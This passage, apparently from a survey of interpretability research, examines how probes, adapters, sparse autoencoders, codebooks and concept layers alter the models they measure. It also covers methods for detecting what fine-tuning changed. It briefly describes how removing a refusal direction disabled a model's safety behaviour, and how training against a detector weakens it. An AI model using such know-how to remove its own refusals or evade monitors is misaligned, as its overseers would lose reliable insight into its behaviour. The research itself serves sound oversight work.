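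The electrodes were probably the main cause of that remaining gap. Electrode recordings miss neurons that hardly fire, and they sometimes attribute spikes to the wrong neuron when its neighbours are active. The number of neurons detected implied a density of about 42,000 excitatory neurons per cubic millimetre, but the real figure is around 90,000. Before any correction, about 40% of neurons recorded with electrodes fell into a class that responded reliably to all four kinds of image, compared with about 10% in imaging. Responsiveness in the two methods matched best after the researchers dropped the least active 61% to 93% of the imaged neurons, depending on the area, or kept only the electrode recordings with no detectable contamination. Treating the electrode recordings as the truth would therefore have meant wrongly attributing the whole difference to GCaMP.

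### Counterparts in a neural network

| Artefact in neuroscience | Control | Counterpart in a neural network | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCaMP mice have abnormal brain activity | Record from mice with and without GCaMP, using electrodes | An adapter changes the model's behaviour | Run the original and instrumented models on the same inputs |
| A small window misses the events | Image the whole hemisphere | The change appears only with certain prompts | Test many kinds of input, including the prompts used in training |
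| Surgery, virus or foreign protein does the harm | Inject a virus with plain fluorescent protein | Any added training changes the model | Train a sham instrument of the same size |
| Cre damages cells without a target | Use mice with Cre but no LoxP-tagged gene | The special prompt or merged weights alter the outputs | Keep that set-up but leave out the trained adapter |
| A gene lands in a harmful place | Repeat in an independently made line | The report depends on the chosen layer or random starting values | Retrain with other layers and starting values |
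| Expression leaks into the wrong cells | Test the DNA; check littermates without Cre | The instrument reports a habit in a model that lacks it | Run it on models without the habit |
| A high dose of virus causes waves or seizures | Dilute the virus | A strong adapter overwhelms the model | Lower the multiplier s and see whether the report survives |
| The glow misses and delays spikes | Record spikes and light together; model the indicator | A surrogate or transcoder drops part of the signal | Compare its output with the model's own activations |

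AI researchers can check an instrument's effect more directly than neuroscientists can. No mouse can go through the same moment twice, once with GCaMP and once without. Siegle and colleagues therefore needed dozens of animals to look for a difference between groups, and they could have missed an effect that raised activity in some neurons and lowered it in others. A researcher with a saved copy of a neural network can run the same input through the original and instrumented versions and compare every number. Apart from small rounding errors, any difference comes from the instrument. The choice of inputs still matters. For example, the effect of Nief and colleagues' wolf adapter nearly disappeared without the system prompt used in training.

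An instrument also can't poison a network as it can a cell. A probe can take a million readings without using up anything the model needs, and nothing builds up over six weeks. A researcher can also switch an adapter off at once, while the change Cre makes to a neuron's DNA is permanent, so the dose comparison is loose. The closest equivalent to GCaMP in a developing brain is an instrument attached while the model is still training, because the rest of the network can then adapt to it.

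Neuroscientists can also check their instruments more directly than researchers who study models can. Huang and colleagues could use an electrode to count the spikes that a cell's light was supposed to show. Model researchers can read a network's activations exactly, but no reading directly settles whether a sentence such as "the model intends to add spelling mistakes" is true, so they resort to planted behaviours.

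## Testing whether the model has changed

In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer for each token, subtracting the original model's activations from the instrumented model's gives about 131,000 differences per token, most of unknown importance. It makes sense to compare the models' outputs first, because their meaning is clear, then their activations, and finally how both models respond to the same intervention.

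| Step | What to compare | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Next-token probabilities on identical text; answers generated with the same seed | Changed behaviour on the tested prompts | Rare changes; internal changes that cancel out before the last layer |
| Activations | The list of numbers at each layer | Where the internal state moves, and how far | Whether later layers use the difference |
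| Interventions | The effect of the same edit on both models | Whether the outputs still depend on the same internal parts | Changes in parts that nobody edited |

### Keeping everything else equal

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Fixing the sampling seed, the number that starts the random generator, removes most of this variation, but only until the original and instrumented models pick different tokens. After that they are continuing different texts, and one changed word can lead to unrelated answers. Giving both models the same finished text and comparing their probabilities at every position is more reliable. The texts should come from both models, because text from the original may never include the situations in which the instrumented model goes wrong.

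Testers should also run the original model twice and compare the results. Rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many prompts the computer processes together, so this comparison shows how much difference to expect when the model hasn't changed. When testers compare the original with the instrumented model, the instrument has to be on and any special prompt it uses has to be included.

The comparison also needs a sham instrument, to show how much any added training changes the model. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice that played down symptoms. Their sham, or "placebo", was a second adapter trained with the same settings on correct advice. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the original model recommended urgent care 29% of the time. Training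 on the harmful advice lowered that rate by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The placebo's effect was not statistically significant, but its interval ran from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 18, so 93 prompts were too few to show that it had no effect.

### Averages and rare changes

An average over prompts can hide large changes, just as an average over positions can. Suppose an instrument leaves the model's output unchanged on 990 of 1,000 prompts and shifts it by 2 nats on each of the other ten. The mean KL divergence is 10 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.02 nats, about the same as if the instrument had turned a 50–50 choice into 60–40 on every prompt. But on the ten shifted prompts, a token that the original model assigned a probability of 100% could have fallen to 13.5%, because −ln 0.135 ≈ 2.

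The maximum and the share of prompts above a chosen threshold reveal the problem here. The median and the 95th percentile are both zero, so they are no better than the mean. Somebody should also read the worst cases in full.

The sample also has to include some of the affected prompts. If an instrument changes a fraction p of all prompts, the chance that n random ones include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. Finding no changes in 300 random prompts therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles a million prompts a day would give 10,000 changed answers. The upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a change. The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use.

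### Choosing prompts where change is likely

Targeted testing can find rare changes with far fewer prompts. Suppose 1% of a model's prompts are about medicines, and an instrument changes only the answers to half of those. A random sample of 300 prompts would miss the problem 22% of the time, whereas 300 prompts about medicines would show it about 150 times. A random sample is still necessary because a targeted one can't measure the overall rate of changed answers.

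The first prompts to try are those used to train the instrument, with the same system prompt, because an effect like the wolf adapter's can depend on the system prompt. Prompts with a similar topic or format come next, followed by prompts for which the original model's top answers were almost equally likely, because a small shift can change the answer. Requests that the original model refuses should be tested separately, because a mistake there is serious.

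The method in *Diff Mining* (2026) automates part of the search. It runs both models over a large body of text and compares their logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. It then ranks the tokens by how much fine-tuning affected their scores. If drug names rank highest, the next test prompts should be about drugs.

A language model can also read the two models' answers and describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved version of this method performed about as well as one based on the models' internal features. Neither method can reliably find a behaviour that appears only after an unusual phrase, unless the text contains that phrase.

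### Comparing activations layer by layer

Researchers usually compare two lists of activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Like the fraction of variance explained, it can miss a small component that determines the answer. The lists (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but they lead to opposite answers if the next layer uses only the sign of the second number.

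Ciaperoni and colleagues used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. The harmful-advice adapter left the early layers nearly unchanged and altered the last three, with the largest difference at the third from the end. Paraphrased prompts gave almost the same pattern.

CKA has a serious weakness as a test of instruments because it subtracts the average activation before comparing. If an adapter added the same vector to the activations for every input, CKA would stay at 1, even though every later layer would receive different values. Rotating all the activations together would not affect CKA either. Subtracting the original model's activations from the instrumented model's detects both changes. This works here because the instrumented model starts with the original's coordinates.

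Narrow fine-tuning seems to add a nearly constant vector to a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a single theme, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across the samples. To read an average difference, they inserted it into a prompt that leads the model to name a matching token. Depending on the model and the type of training, 20% to 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the theme. Adding the difference to the activations while the model generated text made that text resemble the fine-tuning data.

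Minder and colleagues then asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned. It identified the general theme for 91% of the models when it had the activation differences and up to five test prompts, but for only 39% without the differences, even with 50 test prompts. Its answers scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on 30% of the models with the differences and 1% without them.

Training an adapter only to produce self-descriptions is also narrow, so it probably leaves a similar trace. The model's answers to unrelated questions might look normal even though the activations behind them have shifted.

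These traces also affect the model's predictions. In three models, the researchers replaced the part of the activation that lay along the trace with the value from the original model. All three then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two predicted ordinary text better. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much that replacing other parts of its activations was about as disruptive, which made its result on ordinary text hard to interpret.

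Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed much of the trace. When there was as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, none of the GPT-5 agents averaged more than 2 out of 5. For Llama 3.2 1B, a tenth as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data was enough, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. So a model may have changed in a less uniform way even if this test detects nothing.

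### Whether a dictionary made for the original still fits

Researchers often read activations with a sparse autoencoder, an instrument that rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a dictionary entry called a feature, and zᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Most zᵢ are zero for any one input. Training a good dictionary takes a lot of compute, so reusing the original model's dictionary after fine-tuning would be convenient.

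Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, took dictionaries trained on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The reconstructions became 7% to 8% worse in total. About 5 percentage points of that came from using chat text instead of ordinary text, and only 2 to 3 came from the change of model, so by this measure the old dictionaries still fit well.

But the chat models often used different features in it. Galichin and colleagues examined the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the two models' activations differed most. They divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got values from 0.1 to 0.5, where 1 would mean identical sets. This doesn't show how much the sets overlapped on the other tokens, where the activations differed less.

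The difference affected how one of the models, Gemma 2 2B, refused harmful requests. The researchers selected the 64 features that responded most specifically to such requests in the chat model, and the 64 that did so in the base model. Only five were in both groups. They used each group to approximate the direction in the activations that controls refusal, then removed that direction from the chat model. Removing the chat group's direction lowered the model's safety score from 1.0 to about 0.1, while removing the base group's lowered it only to about 0.7. Despite the good reconstruction, a researcher who relied on the features that mattered in the base model would have missed most of the chat model's refusal mechanism.

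Smaller amounts of training can have a similar effect. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, using at most 2,000 examples each. The cosine similarity between old and new activations never fell below 0.96, but the similarity between old and new feature strengths fell to 0.557 at layer 22 of 26 after training on logical inference, and to 0.873 after 50 examples of tool use. Some of this drop may be unimportant, because a feature switches on only above a threshold and a tiny shift can push a weak one across it. A placebo like the one Ciaperoni and colleagues used would show how much of the drop training of any kind would cause.

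Dictionaries made for the original model are most likely to fail in the last layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested this on Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The base model's dictionaries worked in the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest. Sometimes the failure is more general, as with the first Gemma 2B. Dictionaries made for its base model do not work on the instruction-tuned version, whose weights had moved unusually far.

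When an old dictionary fits badly, the cause may be the new text rather than a change in the model. Barez and colleagues describe a way to separate these two causes by continuing to train the dictionary in three stages. The first stage uses the original model running on the fine-tuning data, the second uses the fine-tuned model on the original data, and the third uses the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning data.

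Another method, the crosscoder, learns a single dictionary for both models. Standard crosscoders have trouble with narrow fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of the model's behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, gave extra weight to directions that differ between the models and found features that caused the trained behaviour in ten test models. Their method outperformed others based on sparse autoencoders but only matched methods that don't use them, so subtracting activations is a reasonable first step.

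Any of these comparisons can reveal what training has suppressed, which studying the fine-tuned model alone would not. Ciaperoni and colleagues found that eight of the 20 features that changed most in the harmful-advice model had become weaker. None of the eight was among that model's 20 most active features, so a search for strong features in that model would have missed them all.

### The same answer by different steps

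Two models can compute identical final activations in different ways. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) gives a two-layer example, shown here with single numbers. In the original model, the first layer adds 1 to a running total of 0, and the second layer adds a copy of its input, making 2. After fine-tuning, the first layer adds 2 and the second adds nothing. The total is still 2, so comparing the outputs on this input would show no change.

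Their method divides each layer's contribution into two parts. It takes the running total xₗ from the fine-tuned model and also gives it to the original version of the same layer. Whatever the original layer would have added is the pretraining component, PTC, and the remainder is the fine-tuning component, FTC:

PTCₗ = f_original(xₗ, l)

FTCₗ = f_tuned(xₗ, l) − PTCₗ

The split is exact, because the final total always equals the starting value plus all the components. In the example, the first layer's components are 1 and 1. The second layer receives 2, to which the original would have added another 2, so its components are 2 and −2. The pretraining components sum to 3 and the fine-tuning components to −1. The tuning contribution, or TuCo, is the fine-tuning sum as a share of the two:

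TuCo = |ΣFTC| / (|ΣPTC| + |ΣFTC|) = 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25

In a real model, the vertical bars stand for the sum of the absolute values in the list at the prompt's last token. The calculation takes about as much compute as running the model twice, and it requires both sets of weights.

Nuti and colleagues also proved a limit on how far apart the final activations can be:

‖x_tuned − x_original‖ ≤ L · M · (1 + K)ᴸ · β / (1 − β)

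L is the number of layers, M is the largest output an original layer can produce, and K is the most that a layer's output can change per unit of change in its input. β is the largest share due to fine-tuning at any depth, calculated from the running sums up to that depth. If β is zero, the final activations must be identical. Otherwise, the limit is too loose to be a practical guarantee in a large model. With 32 layers and K equal to 1, the factor (1 + K)ᴸ is 4.3 billion.

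Unlike β, TuCo uses only the sums at the last layer. If fine-tuning adds something at one layer and removes it at a later one, TuCo can be close to zero even though the layers in between received altered input. β would reflect the change, but it can also overstate a small contribution very early on, when the sums are still small. For an instrument, plotting the share at every depth is better than relying on either number.

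The researchers gave Llama 2 7B a growing series of questions answered "No", followed by a harmless question. As they added examples, TuCo, which measures fine-tuning's internal contribution, rose even though the final activations of the original and fine-tuned models at first became more alike. They also multiplied the fine-tuning component by factors between 0.75 and 1.25. This changed how often models agreed with various political and religious statements, so the component does affect behaviour.

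TuCo can also help choose prompts. In most of the nine chat models tested, it was clearly higher for conversations than for web text. If an instrument was trained on conversations, testing it only on web text may therefore understate its effect.

### Making the same change in both models

Differences between the two models' activations may not affect the answer, and interventions can test whether they do. In activation patching, an experimenter copies activations from one model's run into the other's. Ciaperoni and colleagues copied the original model's activations into their harmful-advice model at the third layer from the end, and the rate at which it recommended urgent care rose by 11.8 percentage points. The same procedure had no significant effect at an early layer or in the placebo model. Copying the harmful-advice model's activations into the original lowered the original's rate by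 18.3 points.

This shows that the difference at that layer affects the advice, but the change may have started earlier. Activations at a late layer include everything earlier layers have added, so a patch there undoes many changes at once. A patch at an early layer can fail because later altered layers reintroduce the change. To find where the change starts, an experimenter has to patch each layer's own contribution separately.

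Another test is to make the same edit in both models. Suppose an original model and its instrumented version both add numbers correctly, and the original does so by carrying digits. The experimenter erases the activations that hold the carry in both models. If the original now gets 27 + 15 wrong and the instrumented model still gets it right, the instrumented model no longer depends on those activations, even though the two models gave identical answers before the edit. The test covers only the part edited, and a large edit can put either model into a state it would never reach in normal use.

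Edits can also uncover the opposite case, where the outputs have changed but most of the old computation remains. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call the small part that fine-tuning adds a "wrapper". They trained small transformers to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*, so a model could keep counting *a* and add one. Models that had rarely practised counting *b* before fine-tuning tended to learn this shortcut. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the models could count *a* again and got worse at the new task. A probe could also still read the count of *a* from the activations.

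Jain and colleagues found something similar in models that write short children's stories. Models they fine-tuned to stop using plot twists kept much of the ability to write them. After one version of this training, 12% of a model's stories had a twist, the same share as for a control model that had never been trained on stories with twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%.

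All of these models were tiny, and for some experiments the researchers had compiled a known program directly into the weights. They also fine-tuned at learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in the original training. At the higher of these rates, the old count was sometimes harder to recover with a probe, and some of the compiled models began attending to different letters. The results don't establish that a large model's original computation will survive training an instrument, but they show that changed answers are weak evidence that the computation is gone, and that removing neurons or briefly retraining the model can help determine whether it remains.

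## Instruments trained into a finished model

Some developers fine-tune a finished model to make its computation easier to read. For example, they make its intermediate results pass through a small set of states, or cut most of the links between tokens. A description based on these changes can be accurate for the fine-tuned model, because that model computes through the added parts. Whether it also describes the original model depends on how much of the original computation survived the fine-tuning. Developers have mostly compared the models' outputs, which can't show how much survived.

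### Codebooks

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) describes an early design that replaces activations with codes, which are entries in a learned list called a codebook. At each chosen point in a transformer, the design selects the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to the activations and passes on only their sum. Suppose the activations are (3, 1), k is 1, and the codebook holds (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first code has a similarity of 0.95 and the second 0.32, so the later layers receive (1, 0) and the information in the second number is lost. This greatly limits how much information can pass through, since a choice of eight codes out of 10,000 transmits about 91 bits, while 1,024 activations at 16 bits each hold 16,384.

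Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to pretrained models and then trained everything, with nothing frozen, on the loss

L = L_LM + L_MSE

The first term is the ordinary next-token prediction error. The second keeps the codes close to the activations they replace and adjusts only the codebook.

A 410-million-parameter model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles predicted 50.5% of next tokens correctly without codebooks. With a codebook on every attention head and k set to 8, it got 46.7%, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. It also produced text at half the speed, even with a fast method for finding the codes.

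The codes affect the instrumented model's output. When Tamkin and colleagues switched on the codes for football throughout a passage, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%. In a small model trained on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, replacing one state's code with another's moved the model's predictions almost entirely to the second state.

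However, the original model probably did not work through these codes. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only the codebooks, accuracy on the Wikipedia text was 31.2%, compared with 46.2% when the weights were trained too. The frozen model relied on something in its activations that the codes did not carry, and full training compensated by changing the model. The researchers also compared the two models' loss, accuracy and sample texts, but those comparisons do not show whether the original passed through similar states.

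### Concept layers

A concept bottleneck makes a classifier first score a list of concepts that people understand, such as "overpriced" or "generous portions", and then compute its answer from those scores alone. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) describes how to fit one to a finished language model. An added linear layer turns the model's activations into concept scores, and a predictor then turns those scores into a label.

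Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, applied the idea to datasets of up to 560,000 texts. ChatGPT generated between 208 and 476 concepts for each dataset. A sentence-embedding model, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, then scored every training text against every concept. The researchers fine-tuned a language model and its new concept layer together to reproduce these scores, then trained a sparse linear layer to predict the labels from the concepts. With RoBERTa, an older language model, accuracy averaged 96.5% over four datasets, against 96.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

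Part of that accuracy depends on a step that weakens the concept layer's report. Before training the layer, Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different class from the text. If "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, a positive review that complains about the price gets a zero for it. Average accuracy without this step was 92.9%. The step writes the correct answer into the concept labels, so a concept score may partly reflect the text's class rather than the concept, which is a form of substitution.

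The researchers also disabled the "overpriced" concept, which changed the predicted sentiment of 2,726 restaurant and shop reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about prices. This is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if compared with the percentage for reviews that stayed negative.

A concept layer can also pass on information that its labels do not mention, which researchers call leakage. In Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, the image model stays frozen and only the concept layer and the classifier after it are new. Even random concepts gave competitive accuracy. To see why, suppose the frozen model produces two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the concept layer computes

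"stripes" = a₁ + a₂ and "wings" = a₁ − a₂

The names are meaningless, but half the sum of the two scores is a₁ and half their difference is a₂. The final classifier can therefore recover the original activations whatever the names are. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that exact recovery is possible with many more dimensions if the activations lie in a flat subspace and there are at least as many random concepts as that subspace has dimensions.

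They also found two ways that an honest attempt at concept labels goes wrong. Someone may train the concept layer on one set of pictures and use it on pictures that look different. Or the labels may come from another AI model that makes consistent mistakes, such as always marking "sky" and "clouds" together. Random mistakes matter less because they tend to cancel out.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a direct test for leakage, which is in effect a sham instrument. The experimenter shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures, so that they no longer describe them, and retrains the model. On a task with ten classes, accuracy should fall to 10%. Anything higher means the model is getting the answer some other way. Another test is to correct a wrong concept score by hand and see whether the final answer improves. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck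 Models* (2026), only the model trained with a penalty on leakage reliably benefited from such corrections.

Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything a model might write. Sun and colleagues therefore gave Llama3-8B both a concept layer and an unlabelled side layer. The output depends on both, so the model can send everything important through the side layer, leaving the concept scores with no effect on the output. Two of the five terms in their loss keep information about the concepts out of the side layer. The other three train the concept scores, train next-token prediction, and keep the connections from concepts to words sparse.

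Those last two terms barely changed how accurately the concept layer recognized a text's topic, but they greatly increased the topic score's control over what the model wrote. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, recognition was 99.3% accurate without the two terms and 99.2% with them. When the researchers forced one topic score to a high value, the model wrote about that topic 21% of the time without the terms and 76% with them. Checking only recognition accuracy would therefore not have revealed that the model mostly bypassed the concept layer when trained without the terms.

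The effect on fluency varied by dataset. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns a text low probability. On Yelp reviews it rose from 6.6 with ordinary fine-tuning to 13.0, while on DBpedia it fell slightly. They consider differences of this size unimportant, since the perplexity of broken text can reach about 500.

All these accuracy comparisons measure the models' outputs. Even a correct, leakage-free concept score describes how the new classifier reaches its answer, and the original classifier may have reached its answer differently. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) points out that many of these designs have a single concept stage near the output, so they reveal little about how the earlier layers produce the concepts.

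### Attention with most of its links removed

In an attention layer, each token can draw information from every earlier token, and a researcher tracing an answer may have to follow thousands of weak links. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned finished models to use far fewer. They put a gate on each link between a token i and a token j. The gate is either open or shut, and the probability that it is open is

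P(open) = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the lists of numbers that attention already computes to measure how relevant token j is to token i, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A closed gate completely blocks the link between the two tokens.

The training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the next-token loss at or below a target τ. In practice it adjusts a multiplier λ in

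(expected number of open gates) + λ · (loss − τ)

When the loss is below the target, λ falls and the pressure to shut gates has more effect. When the loss exceeds the target, λ rises and the model recovers. The researchers also found that penalizing KL divergence from the original model helped.

They trained all the weights of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For the seven-billion-parameter OLMo, they froze the weights and trained an adapter. Restoring the original OLMo would require both switching off the adapter and holding all the gates open.

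Average performance fell only slightly. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from an original 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links and OLMo kept 0.44%. On GPT-2's 64-token passages, that is fewer than ten links per attention head.

The instrumented models are much easier to study. Draye and colleagues added attention heads in order of importance until they accounted for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer in a letter-copying task. This took 9 heads in the sparse model and 61 in the original. Over several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

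Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the original model's attention was redundant and that sparsity reveals a minimal backbone. But the training may also have replaced the original method with a simpler one. The drop from 61 heads to 9 suggests some change of this kind. Under the same ranking method, the original's nine most important heads did not reach 90%, so the other 52 were contributing something. In the sparse model, either the nine heads now do that work or the model no longer does it.

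In their introductory example, the researchers trained two tiny transformers to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on links. Both gave correct sums, but by very different methods. The penalized model looked up the two digits and then used the carry only if it needed one, while the other spread information about every digit across all the positions. A diagram of the first model would therefore be a poor guide to the second.

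An experimenter could test which explanation is right for GPT-2 by disabling the same heads in the original and sparse models and comparing how much each model's performance drops. The main experiments compare the sizes of the two circuits, which can't show whether one is preserved in the other. Barez and colleagues say the main limitation of this approach is that it requires fine-tuning a trained model. Draye and colleagues themselves advise against treating the sparse circuits as complete explanations of behaviour.

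### Adapting a model to a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations from dictionary features. It normally runs on copies of the activations, so it doesn't affect the model. If a researcher replaces the original activations with the reconstruction, so that later layers run on the features alone, the model gets worse. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) cites earlier work in which inserting a sparse autoencoder into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

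Most researchers respond by improving the dictionary. Chen and colleagues instead changed the model to suit the dictionary. They froze both the autoencoder and the original weights, inserted the autoencoder after one layer, and trained adapters to minimize

KL(ŷ, y)

where y is the original model's distribution over next tokens and ŷ is the distribution with the autoencoder and adapters in place. The original model is the target here, unlike in the codebook and concept designs, where the main target is a correct answer.

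The adapters reversed 30% to 55% of the increase in loss that the autoencoder caused. On MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, the original Gemma-2-2B scored 49.3%. Inserting the autoencoder lowered the score to 44.2%, and the adapters raised it to 45.8%. Although the adapters reduced the average loss, they increased it on 37% of tokens.

Of the developers of these four designs, only Chen and colleagues directly compared their model's activations with the original's to see whether it still followed the same computational path. Earlier researchers had worried that training on KL divergence would produce the right outputs through unusual activations. Over 500,000 tokens, activations in the layers after the autoencoder were slightly closer to the original's with the adapters on, and the cosine similarity was slightly higher. Chen and colleagues conclude that the adapted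 model follows a path closer to the original's than the unadapted model with the same autoencoder does.

That is good evidence against a wholly new computation, but it compares two altered models. The adapted one can be closer to the original and still differ from it noticeably. Adapters on the single layer after the autoencoder gave 88% of the improvement, so most of the repair may be simple. But all the information that reaches that layer has come through the dictionary, so if the dictionary has dropped something, the adapter can only reconstruct it from the remaining features. A feature may then influence later layers in a way it did not in the original.

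The position of the adapters matters too. With one type of autoencoder, Chen and colleagues adapted only the later layers. With another, they adapted every layer, including those before the autoencoder, so the autoencoder describes activations the original model might never have produced. They acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some uses, and that they have not shown their method finds more faithful circuits.

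### Detectors that train the model they read

A detector can be more accurate if the model changes to make detection easier. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag names, dates and citations that a language model had made up. They had Claude 4 Sonnet label the items by checking them with web searches. A human checker agreed with its labels in 42 of 50 cases.

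The simplest version is a linear probe near the top of the model, with the model frozen. The stronger version adds an adapter to all the layers below the probe and trains the two together:

L_total = (1 − λ) · L_probe + λ · L_KL

L_probe is the error in labelling tokens as made up or not, and L_KL is the KL divergence between the adapted model and the frozen original. Training optimizes only detection when λ is zero, and mostly penalizes changes to the model's outputs when λ is near 1. The researchers also tried replacing L_KL with the ordinary next-token loss on text.

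The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fabricated item a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the win rate, GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers with the original's.

| Detector | KL divergence | Win rate against the original | MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, model frozen | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
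| With adapter, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| With adapter, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| With adapter, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |
| With adapter, next-token loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |

The KL penalty at 0.5 kept 90% of the gain in AUC and removed 96% of the divergence, and Obeso and colleagues recommend this setting. The weak penalty halved the divergence but did not improve the answers. The next-token loss is a poor substitute for the KL penalty, because a model can keep predicting ordinary text well while drifting away from the original. Training with the next-token loss gave the best exam score in the table, but more than ten times the divergence of the recommended setting.

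Even the recommended setting doesn't fully restore the original model. The 90% interval for its win rate runs from about 51% to 55%, which suggests that its answers still differ slightly. The divergence of 0.005 is an average over replies to 750 prompts, so it could hide large changes on a few of them. The penalty applies only to outputs, so the adapter can rearrange the activations below the probe as long as the next-token probabilities stay the same.

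Some adapters changed the behavior the detector was supposed to measure. With a weak penalty and the probe at the last layer, the model became more cautious about facts. In one case, the original Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave the wrong name for a referee, while the adapted model also gave a wrong answer but added that it could not confirm it. Obeso and colleagues describe these examples as anecdotal, and they did not see the effect with the probe in its usual position. Fewer fabrications would be welcome in a product, but the change interferes with measuring how often the original model makes things up.

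It's also unclear how much the detector's score reflects the model itself. Obeso and colleagues ran detectors built on one model over text written by another, and AUC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. They infer that the detectors mostly pick up general signs of factual accuracy. Such a detector can be useful for fact-checking, but its score is weak evidence that the model that wrote the text had any internal sign of making something up.

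### Which model to report on

If a developer deploys the altered model, the instrument's report only has to be true of that model, and what the original computed matters much less. But safety tests on the original do not automatically apply to the altered model, so the developer has to repeat them with the instrument attached.

A developer can instead keep the original model and accept weaker instruments. In long answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a probe on the frozen model caught 59% of fabricated items and a detector with an adapter caught 68%, when each falsely flagged 10% of genuine items. Neither is good enough for unsupervised use, and Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method. Training either the original or the adapted model against a detector can make that detector unreliable.

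Because an adapter can be switched off, the original model can write the answer without it, and the same model can then read the finished answer with the adapter on and score it. Users get exactly the original model's text, but scoring requires a second pass. Obeso and colleagues measured AUC in a similar way, testing the detectors on text that the original models had written. When the adapted model writes and scores in one pass, its text may differ from the original's, and the published AUC may not hold.

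The compromise protects the answer, but the score is still not a reading of the original model's activations. If an investigator wants to know why a deployed model gave dangerous medical advice last month, a sparse or codebook version of that model can suggest mechanisms to look for, but the investigator still has to test them in the original.

### Building the instrument in from the start

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, argue that developers should avoid this choice by training for interpretability from the start. They object that ordinary training does nothing to make later explanations valid. They also point out that two models with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so even a faithful explanation may depend on which model training happened to produce.

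They set five conditions for a model to count as inherently interpretable. The parts named in an explanation must help produce the output. The explanation must predict what happens when someone changes those parts. The changes must be of a kind that occurred in training. The human labels must describe the parts accurately. The labelled parts must account for a stated share of the prediction, with the rest disclosed.

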